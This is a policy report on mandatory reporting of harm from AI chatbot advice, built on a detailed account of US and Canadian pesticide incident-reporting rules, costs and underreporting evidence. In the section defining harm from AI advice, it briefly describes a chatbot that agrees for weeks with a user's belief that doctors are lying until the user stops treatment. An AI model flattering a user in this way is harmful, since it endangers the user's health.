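# Mandatory reporting of harm from AI advice, modeled on pesticide incident reporting

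## Background on pesticide reporting and on harm from AI advice

Companies that sell pesticides in the United States must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn that a product already on sale may have harmed people, animals, plants or water. Congress created this duty in 1972, and it applies to household ant baits as well as crop sprays.

General-purpose AI refers to models that can be used for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots that answer questions about health, money or law. It has reached billions of users since 2022, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Some of those users are harmed when they act on what they read. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine American industries for lessons on how to report such harm. They note that commentators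 mostly want to borrow the voluntary systems used for aviation or medicines. The nine industries also included pesticides, which are arguably a closer parallel.

### Registration, and what tests before sale miss

Under American law, a pesticide is any substance meant to prevent, destroy, repel or mitigate a pest. The term also covers a few related substances, such as defoliants. With narrow exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide until EPA has registered it. A registration is a license for a particular product with a particular label, and the company that holds it is the registrant. EPA's *About Pesticide Registration* lists what an applicant must submit, including the identity and quantity of every chemical in the product, data on risks to health and wildlife, and the proposed directions for use. The applicant generates the studies itself, though some data come from published literature,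 according to *Data Requirements for Pesticide Registration* from the National Pesticide Information Center (NPIC), an advice service at Oregon State University.

EPA registers a pesticide if the product, used in the common way, will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment." The phrase also covers harm to people. To decide what is "unreasonable," EPA weighs the risks against the economic and social benefits, so a registered pesticide can still do some harm. EPA also approves the wording of the label, and anyone who uses the product in a way that conflicts with the label breaks federal law. EPA must review each registration at least once every 15 years.

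Pre-sale tests leave gaps that a review so far off cannot fill quickly. Milner and Boyd (2017), in *Toward pesticidovigilance*, compared pesticides with medicines. A new medicine goes through three phases of trials on growing numbers of patients, then a fourth phase of monitoring once doctors prescribe it. Pesticides go through laboratory and field trials on particular test species, but these trials poorly predict what happens when farmers treat whole landscapes. Milner and Boyd found no equivalent of the fourth phase for pesticides. They wrote that it is "false" to assume that a chemical that passes its tests is harmless at industrial scale.

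Benbrook (2018), in *Why Regulators Lost Track and Control of Pesticide Risks*, points to a different gap. Regulators assess risk from studies of the nearly pure active ingredient, the chemical that kills the pest, while buyers spray a formulated product that contains other substances and is often considerably riskier. The way a pesticide is used can also change while its active ingredient stays the same. Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller glyphosate, could cite more than 20 years of use without serious trouble from resistant weeds. Crops bred to survive glyphosate then let farmers spray a growing field several times a season. Scientists confirmed the first resistant weed in a field of these soybeans in 2001, five years after the crops were launched.

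EPA approved Imprelis, a lawn weedkiller made by DuPont, in August 2010. In June 2011 state agencies began to pass on complaints of damaged evergreens. By that August, DuPont had submitted over 7,000 reports of damaged or dead trees by EPA's count, mostly Norway spruce and white pine, and EPA halted sales the same month. In its case summary, *E.I. du Pont de Nemours and Company FIFRA Settlement*, EPA alleges that DuPont failed to submit on time 18 field trial reports that indicated possible harm. If the allegation is right, the trials had produced warning signs that EPA did not have. DuPont paid a penalty to settle the case.

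### The duty to report after sale

Section 6(a)(2) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a registrant that has "additional factual information regarding unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" after registration to submit it to EPA. EPA's *Incident Reporting by Pesticide Manufacturers/Registrants* describes the two main kinds of information, new findings from scientific studies and reports that somebody or something was harmed.

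FIFRA dates from 1947. Congress completely rewrote it in the *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*. In *McGill v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), a federal appeals court cited section 6(a)(2) as an example of how the rewrite increased the information companies had to give EPA.

That one sentence did not say whether an angry phone call counts as "factual information", or whether a company must believe a complaint before it has to pass it on. EPA took more than 25 years to settle such questions in a binding form, and the preamble to its *Reporting Requirements For Risk/Benefit Information* (1997) recounts the attempts. In 1978 the agency took the broad view that information was reportable if, supposing it were true, it would be relevant to whether or how the pesticide should stay on the market, even if it proved nothing. A year later EPA listed kinds of information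 that it did not currently need and would not punish companies for withholding. A 1985 rule was supposed to take effect on a date that EPA would announce, but EPA never announced one. A proposal followed in 1992 and a further draft in 1996. The final rule, which specifies who must report what, in what form and by when, appeared in September 1997 and took effect on June 16, 1998.

The preamble also explains the reason for the duty. EPA can order a company to produce any data it knows it needs, but a registrant may discover, through its own research or its customers' complaints, a problem that nobody at the agency has thought of. Reports made after a pesticide goes on sale therefore help EPA keep checking its original decision to register the product. They can lead EPA to change a label, ask for more studies, or in the worst case cancel the registration.

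Companies argued that they should be allowed to verify a complaint before reporting it, but EPA refused. It accepted that many reports would turn out to be invalid, and let companies dispute a report when they submitted it or later. This choice favors speed over accuracy, which explains many of the strengths and weaknesses of the data.

### How reports reach EPA

An incident report is a record that a named product may have harmed a person, animal, plant, water or property. Registrants are only one source. EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Incidents* also lists:

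- state pesticide agencies, which investigate suspected misuse;
- NPIC, which takes calls from the public, doctors and vets, and sends EPA summaries without personal details;
- poison control centers, through their national association;
- SENSOR-Pesticides, a federal program on illness at work, which investigates cases in depth to confirm them;
- members of the public, who can email EPA directly.

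Most of this ends up in the Incident Data System, a database that holds individual incident reports and aggregate reports. The individual reports describe what happened, while the aggregate reports are bulk counts that give the product and severity without describing what happened. According to EPA's *About the Incident Data System (IDS)*, the agency has "limited confidence in the accuracy and validity of the data" and does not routinely check whether the pesticide caused the harm. Two people who report the same sick dog create two entries, and a later update creates another. Until July 2023, outsiders who wanted to see the data generally had to file a freedom-of-information request or wait for a summary in a registration review. That month, EPA (2023) put ten years of incidents online and promised monthly updates.

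### Terms for reading incident reports

Suppose a homeowner's Norway spruce turns brown a few weeks after a contractor treats the lawn with Imprelis.

The homeowner may blame a dry summer and tell nobody, or may complain to the contractor, who doesn't report it. Either way, EPA never hears of it. *Underreporting* is the gap between the harms that occur and those reported to the regulator. Its size is inherently hard to know, and Milner and Boyd could find no estimate of it for pesticides. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product complained to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. In the Imprelis case, newspapers reported that DuPont received over 30,000 claims for compensation, compared with the 7,000-odd incident reports. The two figures do not measure the same thing, since one report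 can cover several trees or owners and some claims may have been unfounded, but the prospect of money clearly brings people forward.

The next step is *attribution*, judging whether the product caused the harm. DuPont's own test data confirmed that Imprelis can damage or kill Norway spruce, so it is reasonable to suspect the product. But disease or drought can also kill a spruce, so the data do not establish what happened to this tree.

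A *signal* is a pattern in incident reports that suggests a product may be causing harm and deserves investigation. One brown spruce would not alarm anybody at EPA, but reports of many brown spruces near lawns treated with the same new product, across Indiana, Illinois, Michigan and neighboring states in a single season, are a signal. A signal can appear even when it is doubtful whether the product caused the harm in each individual case, and it can turn out to be a false alarm.

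How alarming 7,000 reports are depends on the *denominator*, the amount of sales, use or exposure by which we divide the count to get a rate. In an invented example where each report stands for one lawn, the rate would be 0.7% if contractors had treated a million lawns and 7% if they had treated 100,000. Without a denominator, a safe product can look worse than a dangerous one simply because more people use it.

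All of this assumes *passive surveillance*, in which EPA waits for people or companies to send reports. In *active surveillance*, officials look for harm without waiting for a report. State inspectors might visit a random sample of treated lawns and examine the trees. This would catch the spruce whose owner blamed the weather, and would also supply the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm. Active surveillance costs much more, but governments already do something similar when they test samples of food for pesticide residues.

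### What counts as harm from AI advice

In this report, harm from AI advice means that a person acts on a model's answer, or is led on by a conversation with it, and is hurt. For example, someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, gets a wrong answer and takes both. Harm can also happen without any single wrong answer, as when a chatbot agrees over several weeks with a user's growing conviction that the doctors are lying, and the user stops treatment. The injury can be to health, money or legal position. It seems sensible to include cases where a parent follows a chatbot's advice and gives a child the wrong dose, since the parent was trying to help.

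Many events called AI incidents fall outside the category of harm from AI advice. Wei and Heim distinguish safety, which protects people from AI systems, from security, which protects AI systems from people. Cyberattacks on developers and model theft are security incidents, so they don't count here. Neither does misuse against others, such as the $25.6 million scam and the planned explosives attacks that Wei and Heim mention. Those users want the harm and have a strong reason to hide it, whereas a user hurt by bad advice has a reason to complain. Wei and Heim also mention an AI system that accidentally deleted a company's code, but that system did the damage directly, not through someone acting on its advice.

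*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several official definitions of an AI incident. The definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers any injury to health to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly," so it could include harm from bad advice. California's law on the most advanced models covers stolen models, loss of control and catastrophe, and one person poisoned by a wrong answer would not normally qualify. The paper also lists as an open question whether one model's failure that harms many people counts as one incident or many.

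### Why compare the two, and where they differ first

Huge numbers of people use pesticides and chatbots at home with no professional present. Prescription medicines, the more obvious model, involve a doctor who may notice that something went wrong. Harms from pesticides and chatbots are scattered, so no single victim, clinic or police force sees enough cases to spot a pattern. Wei and Heim chose pesticides as their example of wide reporting coverage for this reason. The long distribution chain for pesticides has produced what they call an "enormous web" of farm workers, poison centers, doctors and agencies that share reports.

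Pesticide makers and AI companies also tend to know more about their products than regulators do. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) make this a main argument for what they call adverse event reporting for AI, a form of passive surveillance. They argue that some risks of a general-purpose model show up only in use, and that the companies that build and run it are usually better placed than regulators to see them.

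"The maker" may be two companies, a developer that makes the model and a deployer that offers it to users in a product. Today they are often the same firm. Where they differ, the poll figures suggest that complaints will go to the deployer, much as the homeowner's went to the contractor. Providers run automated filters over what users type and what models answer, and review logs afterwards, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, but some harms surface only when the people affected report them. A developer can have the full record of a conversation without knowing that the user ended up in the hospital. AI incident reporting also has no better denominators by default than pesticide reporting does. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists better reporting of exposure among the things needed to monitor AI harms accurately.

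The most obvious difference between pesticides and advice is that advice does harm only when someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. The herbicide Imprelis killed spruces regardless of what their owners thought of it. A toxicologist can raise a chemical's dose step by step, watch the damage grow, and expect roughly the same result in the next tree of the same species. By contrast, after reading the same paragraph about stopping a medicine, one person may ask a pharmacist and another may end up in the emergency room. Human choice matters with pesticides too, but if a gardener doubles the recommended amount, investigators can judge that choice against a fixed standard, the approved label. A chatbot's answer has no such label, and the next user may get a different answer to the same question. To attribute an injury to advice, an investigator would have to find out what the person read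 and what they would have done without it.

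## What the law makes pesticide manufacturers report

The 1997 rule that puts section 6(a)(2) into practice is Part 159 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers incidents, scientific studies, expert opinions and other information that might affect a product's registration. Incidents account for nearly all of the volume of reports.

### The reporting trigger

The *reporting trigger* is the set of facts that oblige a company to report once it knows them. For an incident, EPA lists three conditions in §159.184(a), and all of them must hold:

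- The registrant knows, or has heard from somebody, that a person or a non-target organism may have had contact with a pesticide. A non-target organism is any living thing that the user did not intend, or had no legal permission, to control.
- The registrant knows, or has heard from somebody, that the person or organism suffered a toxic or adverse effect, or may suffer a delayed or chronic one in the future.
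- The registrant has, or could obtain, the place where the incident happened, the pesticide or product involved, and the name of a person to contact.

The duty to report doesn't depend on proof that the pesticide caused the effect. EPA gave the example of someone who develops tremors shortly after using a pesticide. Common sense suggests a link, so the company must report the case even if no doctor has seen the person.

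EPA's 1992 draft was narrower than the final rule. A company would have had to report a case with a single victim only if the effect was new or unusually severe, or if the company or a qualified person had concluded that the pesticide might have caused it. With three or more victims, the company's opinion about the cause would not have mattered. EPA dropped this distinction from the final rule because it had missed much valuable information while higher reporting thresholds were in force. Some companies had been slow to report lawsuits alleging harm.

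Companies objected that EPA would receive more unsubstantiated reports than it could handle. EPA was also worried about the volume but thought it could manage by allowing more time and accepting only counts for minor cases. It argued that many companies already had procedures for logging complaints, so forwarding them should not add much work. It also promised not to treat a report as an admission that the product was at fault.

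The condition about place, product and contact was itself a concession, meant to screen out anonymous or very incomplete complaints. Under the words "could obtain", a company does not escape the duty just because its call-taker forgot to ask which town the caller lived in. But EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* (2020) states that registrants have no obligation to seek out information about adverse effects. The sensible reading of both is that a company must report when it can easily get these basic facts, but need not investigate further.

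The words about future harm caused more trouble. Some commenters wanted to report only visible illness, but EPA refused because some pesticides may cause birth defects, organ damage or cancer that nobody can see in the short term. Read literally, though, the text would also have covered every worried caller with no symptoms. EPA asked a major poison control center how common such calls were and learned that they made up nearly half of the calls it handled for one large pesticide company. EPA then waived most reports of this kind in a notice to registrants, PR Notice 98-4. The waiver was still in effect in 2020, so the actual duty is narrower than the one written in Part 159.

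### Exceptions

A company can leave out an incident if it knows facts that "clearly establish" that the alleged exposure or the alleged effect did not happen and will not happen. This test is hard to meet, and it concerns whether the events occurred, not whether one caused the other. If a customer vomits after spraying the kitchen, the company must report it even if it has good reason to blame the customer's lunch, because the customer did use the spray and did vomit. The company could leave the incident out if it had proof that the can had never been opened.

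EPA lets a company withhold a study's conclusion that rests on faulty data or a computational error only if the study's authors agree in writing that the conclusion was improper. The company must try with reasonable diligence to reach all of them. The authors must also correct the work or explain why they cannot, and the result must no longer be reportable.

Several exceptions cover effects the label already mentions. A registrant does not have to report damage to plants at the treated site, or non-lethal damage to the treated crop, if the label gives adequate notice of the risk. The exception EPA considered most significant is for minor skin or eye irritation from household products. It applies if the label carries a warning and the irritation resulted from use at a residential site. EPA expected many such complaints, thought them nearly impossible to verify, and doubted they would lead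 it to act.

Manufacturers must report the same sore eyes if a farm worker has them. EPA reasoned that people who use pesticides at work tend to know the hazards and often have training, so if many of them keep getting hurt despite the warning, the agency might need to require a different warning or protective equipment. It planned to review this after three years.

Companies wanted a general exemption for effects that were already known. EPA wrote in the preamble that it "strongly disagrees" because the frequency of an effect is "extremely important information" for its decisions. A rash may be acceptable if one user in a million gets it, but not if one in a hundred does. EPA also deleted a proposed exemption for misuse. If many people misuse a product, the label may be inadequate, or the product may be too dangerous to sell.

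A company does not have to send EPA a published article if a recognized scientific or medical database has abstracted it and the abstract clearly identifies the pesticide. It also does not have to send reports that certain federal agencies, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, have made public. EPA believed it could generally find such work through its own searches. But a company that learns of a reportable result before publication cannot wait until the article is published to report it.

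### Severity categories and deadlines

The company gives each incident a *severity category*, a code for how bad the alleged harm is. The code sets the deadline and the amount of detail. EPA uses five for people:

| Category | Alleged or observed harm | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-A | Death | 15 days after the company learns of the allegation | Individual report |
| H-B | Symptoms that may have been life-threatening, or that led to reproductive harm or lasting disability | Collect for 30 days, then submit within 30 days | Individual report |
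| H-C | Symptoms more pronounced, prolonged or systemic than minor ones, usually calling for treatment, with full recovery | Collect for 30 days, then submit within 30 days | Individual report |
| H-D | Mild symptoms that passed quickly, usually of the skin, eyes or airways | Collect for 90 days, then submit within 60 days | Aggregate count |
| H-E | Unknown or unspecified symptoms, or delayed or chronic harm that may appear later | Collect for 90 days, then submit within 60 days | Aggregate count |

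The collection periods add to the reporting delay. A company that hears of an H-B case on the first day of its 30-day period has about 60 days to report it, and in the slowest class the delay can reach about 150 days. According to the preamble, earlier drafts gave companies 30 days to report everything, but many commenters said they could not describe every incident properly in that time, so EPA adopted a schedule in line with their suggestions.

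EPA planned to look for patterns in the aggregate counts and ask for details only where they seemed useful. But a count of 40 H-D cases looks the same whether 40 people had unrelated rashes or all had the same unusual reaction on the same part of the body.

H-E is an awkward category because it combines vague complaints, which may well be trivial, with fears of cancer or nerve damage years from now, which could be serious. Both go into the slowest reporting class. If a caller says only that a spray "made my husband ill", that complaint also goes into H-E unless the company asks what happened to him.

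Harm to domestic animals, wildlife, plants, water and property has its own codes. The class that gives companies 30 days to collect reports and 30 more to submit them includes harm to 200 or more birds of a flocking species, plant damage over more than 45% of the exposed acreage, and property damage that could have injured somebody, such as a fire. EPA left the death of a domestic animal, code D-A, off that list, so a dog's death falls into the slowest class, alongside mild rashes. If a company learns on January 1 that its product killed a dog, and its collection period starts that day, it can wait until May 30 to tell EPA. Even then, it has to report only a number and doesn't have to describe how the dog died.

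This seems inconsistent with other parts of the same rule. When the rule took effect, EPA also asked companies to report older incidents they had on file, but only the most serious kinds, which included domestic animal deaths. In the aggregate reports, a company must count animal deaths and life-threatening illnesses separately, but it can combine all milder animal cases into a single figure.

EPA can change the reporting requirements for particular products by writing to the companies, and it has used this power to require more information as well as less. EPA says that after complaints about spot-on treatments for pets rose in 2009, it began to require more standardized reports, along with sales figures so that it could calculate incident rates. It later asked makers of certain neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, to report honeybee kills faster and in more detail.

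### A hotline call from first report to update

In a hypothetical case, on March 3 a woman calls the toll-free number on an insect fogger, a can that fills a room with insecticide mist. Her father set it off and went back into the house an hour later. He began to cough and vomit, and spent the afternoon in an emergency department before going home. He is now well. She gives the product's name, her town and her phone number.

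The call-taker suspects a stomach bug, but the call still meets all three conditions. The exception for household irritation does not apply, because vomiting is not a minor skin or eye effect. The company classifies the incident as H-C because the father needed treatment and then recovered. Its current collection period runs from March 1 to March 30, so the report is due by April 29.

An individual report contains four groups of facts, and the company supplies whatever it has of each:

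- **Administrative facts:** who made the complaint, when and where the incident happened, and when the company learned of it.
- **The pesticide:** the product's name, its EPA registration number, its active ingredients and its formulation.
- **The circumstances:** in this case, use of a fogger in a home. The company must also note any evidence that the user did not follow the label. There is some here, because the label told users to stay out for four hours.
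- **The victim:** age and sex, symptoms, how the pesticide got into the body, how long the symptoms took to appear and what medical care the person sought. The company must also state whether the harm came from a suicide attempt, if it knows.

The daughter does not know how much mist her father breathed in, so the company leaves that out of its report. It does not have to call her back to ask. It can also choose the report's format. Trade associations and EPA staff developed voluntary forms in 1998, but there is still no mandatory form, according to EPA's *Consolidated Pesticide Registration Submission Portal*, part of the agency's 2026 request to renew its paperwork approval.

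If the father had only coughed for ten minutes, the manufacturer would have classified the case as H-D and reported it only as part of a quarterly count. EPA would not have learned his age, his symptoms or that he went back in too early.

On May 20 the daughter calls again to say that her father has died of pneumonia and the family blames the fogger. The company must update its report, because this news moves the case from H-C to H-A. The deadline is not entirely clear. EPA's provision on updates allows the same time as for the original report, which here is the slower schedule for H-C, but its provision on deaths allows 15 days from when a company learns of an allegation. A careful company would report by June 4.

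From then on, the company must send EPA any further fact of the kinds listed above, because the case now involves a death. If the family's doctor blames the pneumonia on a long-standing lung disease, the company can submit that opinion to dispute the allegation, but it must still report the death. Milder cases require fewer updates. If the father had lived, the company would have had to report a later blood test only if the result raised the case to H-B or H-A. EPA first planned to require every new detail, but agreed with companies that this would produce many minor submissions of little use.

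### Whose knowledge counts

In the fogger case, the reporting period starts when the call-taker hears the complaint, even if no toxicologist at the company reads it for a month. Under §159.155(d) of EPA's rule, a registrant is treated as knowing something as soon as an officer, employee or agent knows it, provided that person does work related to developing, testing, selling or registering a pesticide, or could reasonably be expected to come across reportable information.

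Companies preferred the wording of the 1985 rule, which covered only people "capable of appreciating the significance" of what they had learned. EPA expected endless disputes about who was capable. It thought it fair to make companies route complaints to someone who understands the rule. Sales representatives who regularly meet farmers should pass on what they hear, and so should anyone who answers calls from the public. Kitchen staff, accountants and most factory workers don't have to, but a factory's safety officer does.

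Agents can include consultants, contract laboratories, investigators and lawyers. Their knowledge counts only if they learned it while acting for the registrant. If a company hires a toxicologist who once studied its pesticide at a university, the hiring alone does not make the old study reportable, but the study becomes reportable if the toxicologist gives the company a copy.

Complaints made to shops are the large gap in the reporting duty. A retailer that sells many companies' products is generally not an agent of any of them, while a dealer that sells only or nearly only one company's products generally is. A complaint to a big hardware store therefore creates no duty to report unless somebody passes it on. If pesticide customers behave like the consumers in the European poll, who mostly went to the retailer or service provider, many complaints never trigger the reporting deadline.

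By contrast, the reporting duty does cover lawyers' files. Some companies asked EPA to exempt material their attorneys had prepared for lawsuits, but EPA saw no good reason to let valuable findings stay hidden merely because a lawyer had suggested the investigation. A company can ask in writing to withhold a particular privileged document, and EPA may agree if the document would not help it judge the product. The lawsuit itself is reportable if it alleges that a pesticide did harm. A company also cannot keep an incident report from the public as a trade secret, because FIFRA opens data on a pesticide's effects to disclosure, though privacy law still allows EPA to withhold medical files.

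A company must also generally keep reporting for five years after it cancels a product or sells its registration to another firm, because people may go on using old stock and may still call the company named on the can. The period is one year if the company has left the pesticide business altogether, and the duty ends once no product with the same active ingredient has been registered in the United States for three years. The five-year limit doesn't apply to information that comes out in a lawsuit, since lawsuits are slow and can produce expert testimony that EPA would rarely get otherwise.

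### Studies, opinions and other information

Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report a scientific study. They must report a study of toxicity to people if it shows harm beyond what earlier submissions showed, such as harm in a different organ, at a lower dose, more often, in a different species or sex, or by a different route into the body. A study that only confirms a known effect generally doesn't have to be reported, unless EPA has formally reviewed the pesticide over that effect within the past five years. Incidents, however, must be reported even if the same illness has been reported many times before, because the repetition is itself new information.

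The reporting duty covers unfinished studies. If serious effects appear partway through a study and can reasonably be attributed to the pesticide, the company must report them before the study ends. If it abandons a study whose results would have been reportable, it must tell EPA and give the reason.

The reporting threshold is especially low for research on human populations. Under §159.170, a company must give EPA information about any study that somebody at the company has concluded, or might reasonably conclude, shows that a correlation may exist between exposure and harm, whether or not the company considers the correlation significant. For example, if a study finds more asthma among orchard workers who sprayed a certain fungicide, the company must report it even if it believes, perhaps correctly, that pollen explains the difference.

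The duty to report opinions was the most disputed part of the rule's general requirements. The statute refers to "factual information," and many companies argued that an opinion is not a fact. EPA replied that the two are hard to separate in toxicology. A pathologist has to judge whether a growth in a laboratory rat is benign or malignant, and decisions about cancer risk rest on such judgements. The final rule covers opinions from the company's own employees and consultants, anyone whose opinion it asked for, and anyone a court could accept as an expert on the subject. If a doctor concludes that a pesticide made a patient ill, the company must report that conclusion even if it thinks the doctor did not investigate properly.

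In a 1980 case brought by two trade associations, a federal district court said that section 6(a)(2) does not cover opinions. EPA maintains that the question was not properly before the court and was not part of its decision. By EPA's account, the court also rejected the broader argument that, once a product is registered, industry decides what counts as an unreasonable adverse effect.

Companies must report some facts that involve no victim. They must tell EPA about residues in food above the legal limit, and about pesticide in water at levels well below the limit for drinking water, which gives an early warning. They must also report certain cases in which a product doesn't work, such as a hospital disinfectant that may not have killed the germs it was supposed to. EPA weighs a pesticide's benefits against its risks, so evidence that the benefits are smaller than it thought can matter as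 much as evidence of harm.

Section 159.195 requires a company to report information not covered by the rest of the rule if it knows, or "reasonably should know," that EPA might see the information, if correct, as a reason for concern about the registration. Examples are a spray that drifts farther than expected, or a flaw that might invalidate a study the company submitted to register its product. A duty this vague could leave companies guessing what would concern a regulator. EPA stated that it would enforce the provision only where a company clearly should have known, and it invited companies in doubt to ask. Breaking any of these reporting duties can bring civil or criminal penalties.

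### Canada's rule

Canada has also required companies to report incidents since April 2007, under the Pest Control Products Incident Reporting Regulations. Companies report to the Pest Management Regulatory Agency, part of Health Canada, and the deadline again depends on the severity of the incident. The main practical difference is that Canada's Pest Control Products Act requires companies to report in the form and manner the health minister directs, whereas American companies can largely choose their own format. The Canadian arrangement should make it easier for a regulator to compare thousands of reports.

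### What reporting costs

EPA must estimate how much paperwork the rule creates whenever it asks the White House Office of Management and Budget to renew its approval. EPA's latest *Respondent and Agency Burden Tables*, prepared for the 2026 request, estimates that reporting and staff training take 350,439 hours and cost $25.4 million a year, assuming 1,832 registrants, 136,119 incidents a year and 730 studies. Incidents account for over 90% of both the hours and the cost.

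EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the public notice of the same request, gives much larger totals: 15,023 respondents, 2.2 million hours and $173 million. Those totals cover the paperwork for pesticide registration in general, most of it for generating the data behind new products. Reporting under section 6(a)(2) takes up about 16% of the hours.

The cost averages about $13,900 per registrant, but EPA found that only 202 companies, about 14% of registrants, submitted any incident reports from 2013 to 2015. In an average year, they sent 891 submissions covering 107,798 incidents. They reported 6,858 of those incidents individually and the other 94% in aggregate counts.

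That split casts some doubt on EPA's cost estimate. EPA estimates that each incident takes 2.37 hours and costs $174, whether it needs a full report or only adds one to a quarterly total. This is probably too much for a typical H-D rash, although somebody still has to take the call and choose a category. The time estimate has barely changed since 1997, when EPA assumed 2.3 hours per submission. EPA sent questionnaires to three companies to check an earlier version of its estimates, but none replied.

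In 1997 EPA expected the rule to take about 83,000 hours a year once companies were used to it, less than a quarter of the current figure. In *Submission of Unreasonable Adverse Effects Information Under FIFRA Section 6(a)(2)* (2014), EPA raised its estimate from 203,236 to 272,246 hours. It attributed the increase to more responses and more registrants, and also mentioned the extra information on pet treatments and bee deaths.

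EPA's share of the work is much smaller. In 2020, EPA budgeted about 13 minutes of staff time per incident, with about eight for screening the report and the rest for filing, tracking and correspondence. The estimate excludes time spent acting against a product after reports raise a concern.

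## How much goes unreported, from audits, enforcement cases and surveys

Section 6(a)(2) applies only to what a company knows, so harm can go unreported at two points. The victim may never tell the company, or the company may know and not tell EPA. Fines and stricter rules can change what a company does with the complaints it receives, but they will not make victims complain. How much a reporting law can achieve therefore depends on which gap is larger.

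### Harm that companies never hear about

In 1995 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared EPA's count of pesticide incidents with that of the poison control centers. *EPA's Efforts to Collect and Take Action on Exposure Incident Data* reported that EPA had received about 12,575 reports since June 1992, on people and animals together. Poison centers had recorded over 150,000 human exposures to pesticides in 1992 and 1993 alone. EPA's total was about a twelfth of theirs, even though it covered nearly three years instead of two.

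The comparison is rough, partly because an exposure is not necessarily an injury. A parent may call because a toddler has touched an ant bait, and the toddler may be fine. EPA staff also sometimes entered a summary of many similar incidents as one record, which made EPA's total too low. But the poison centers' figure was incomplete too. The 64 centers that supplied the national database in 1993 handled about 70% of the poisonings reported to American centers, and people who blame a pesticide rash on soap are unlikely to call one. GAO compared only totals and did not check which of the centers' cases EPA already had, so its figures are good evidence that EPA was missing many cases but do not show what share it was missing.

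The poison centers' association sold some of the missing data, charging $4,400 for four years of data on a single poison, but EPA generally had no money for routine purchases. It sometimes made registrants buy the data instead, as it did in 1993 for 28 chemicals acutely toxic to farm workers. EPA also had not yet entered about 4,450 of the 12,575 reports it had received into its database, mostly because it had too few staff.

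GAO attributed much of the underreporting to FIFRA, which requires only registrants to report. EPA could not require doctors, states or victims to send it reports, and about 87% of the reports it received came from registrants. Many doctors also had too little training to recognize a pesticide poisoning, or did not know that their state required them to report one. California had the country's most comprehensive registry of pesticide illness, but a quarter of rural physicians there did not know they had to report suspected cases to the county health officer, according to a survey by Berkeley researchers that GAO cites.

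*Regulators and Health Care Providers lack Basic Information about Pesticide Exposure*, which argues for a national reporting system, lists obstacles that keep farm workers from seeing a doctor: language barriers, poor access to medical care, not knowing the symptoms of poisoning, and fear that their employer will retaliate. Most workers with mild or moderate symptoms do not seek care. Those who do may have symptoms with many other possible causes, such as nausea or a rash, and few clinical tests can identify the pesticide. Thirty states require health professionals to report pesticide poisonings, but only 12 have the resources to investigate the reports.

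These obstacles compound, so moderate losses at each step can leave most cases unreported. In a hypothetical example, half of sick workers see a doctor, doctors suspect a pesticide in half of those cases, and they report half of the cases they suspect. Only one case in eight then reaches the state.

The same publication quotes two EPA estimates from the early 1990s. Doctors treat 10,000 to 20,000 pesticide poisonings a year, and possibly 40,000. Farm workers suffer "up to 300,000" acute illnesses and injuries a year from pesticides, including unreported and misdiagnosed cases. Together, the estimates suggest that doctors treat between one case in 30 and one in seven, but I would not put much weight on that because 300,000 is an upper limit. GAO's *Pesticides on Farms* (1993) concluded that there was not enough data to determine how many such illnesses occur nationally.

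### Where the dicamba figure of 1 in 25 comes from

Dicamba is a weedkiller that farmers have used for more than fifty years, mostly before their crops came up. From 2017, the EPA let them spray new versions over growing soybeans and cotton bred to tolerate it. Dicamba can evaporate after spraying and drift a mile or more in hot weather, and it curls the leaves of ordinary soybeans into a recognizable cup shape. Complaints rose sharply in the first season.

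EPA's *Dicamba 2021 Report on Dicamba Incidents* gives the often-quoted estimate that about one incident is reported to EPA for every 25 reported to the Department of Agriculture (USDA). *Status of Over-the-Top Dicamba* (Tindall, Becker and colleagues, 2021) traces the estimate to a 2020 memo in which EPA compared the incidents it had received with USDA's 2018 survey of soybean growers. The Midwest Center for Investigative Reporting's *EPA documents show dicamba damage worse than previously thought* (2020) gives some of the underlying numbers. USDA's survey implied that dicamba had damaged 65,000 soybean fields, covering 4.1 million acres, in 2018. From 2017 to 2019, nearly 5,600 farmers reported damage to Bayer and BASF, two of the manufacturers.

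USDA asked farmers directly, so its survey could count damage that nobody had complained about. But the survey figure counts fields, and a farmer with four damaged fields may well make only one complaint, which would exaggerate the gap. The estimate also covers only one crop in one year. EPA had no newer survey for 2021, and relied on meetings with state officials and scientists when it judged that the problem had probably continued.

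Tindall and colleagues mention another EPA estimate, from 1999, that incidents with rat and mouse poisons were underreported by a factor of four. The difference between that estimate and the factor of 25 for dicamba is a good reason not to apply either number to another product. Donley (2022), in *Written Statement of Dr. Nathan Donley*, cited the dicamba figure to a House subcommittee to suggest that the true number of pets harmed by the Seresto flea collar could be far higher than the number of reports. He may be right that the true number is higher, but dog owners and soybean farmers have different reasons to complain or keep quiet.

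The farmers' reasons are fairly clear from a survey by a weed researcher, Doohan, which Tindall and colleagues report. Nearly 300 Midwestern growers of specialty crops answered it, and about 45% had some herbicide drift onto their crops in 2020. They named dicamba most often as the cause, closely followed by a similar weedkiller, 2,4-D. Growers could give several reasons for not reporting:

- 51% worried about bad relations with neighbors.
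- 40% saw no benefit in reporting.
- 32% thought the consequences for the offender were not meaningful.
- 26% could not identify where the drift came from.
- 23% considered the damage minor.
- 10% said that reporting took too much time or paperwork.

Only one grower in ten gave paperwork as a reason for not reporting, though regulators who want more reports often think first of simplifying the form. A better website will not persuade farmers to report a neighbor who sprayed, because they have to go on living beside him.

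Only 6% of the growers reported damage every time they found it. EPA shortens this on its web page to 6% of growers reporting "when herbicide damage was detected", which is easy to misread as 6% of incidents. A grower who reported two incidents out of three would count among the other 94%, so the share of incidents reported could be well above 6%.

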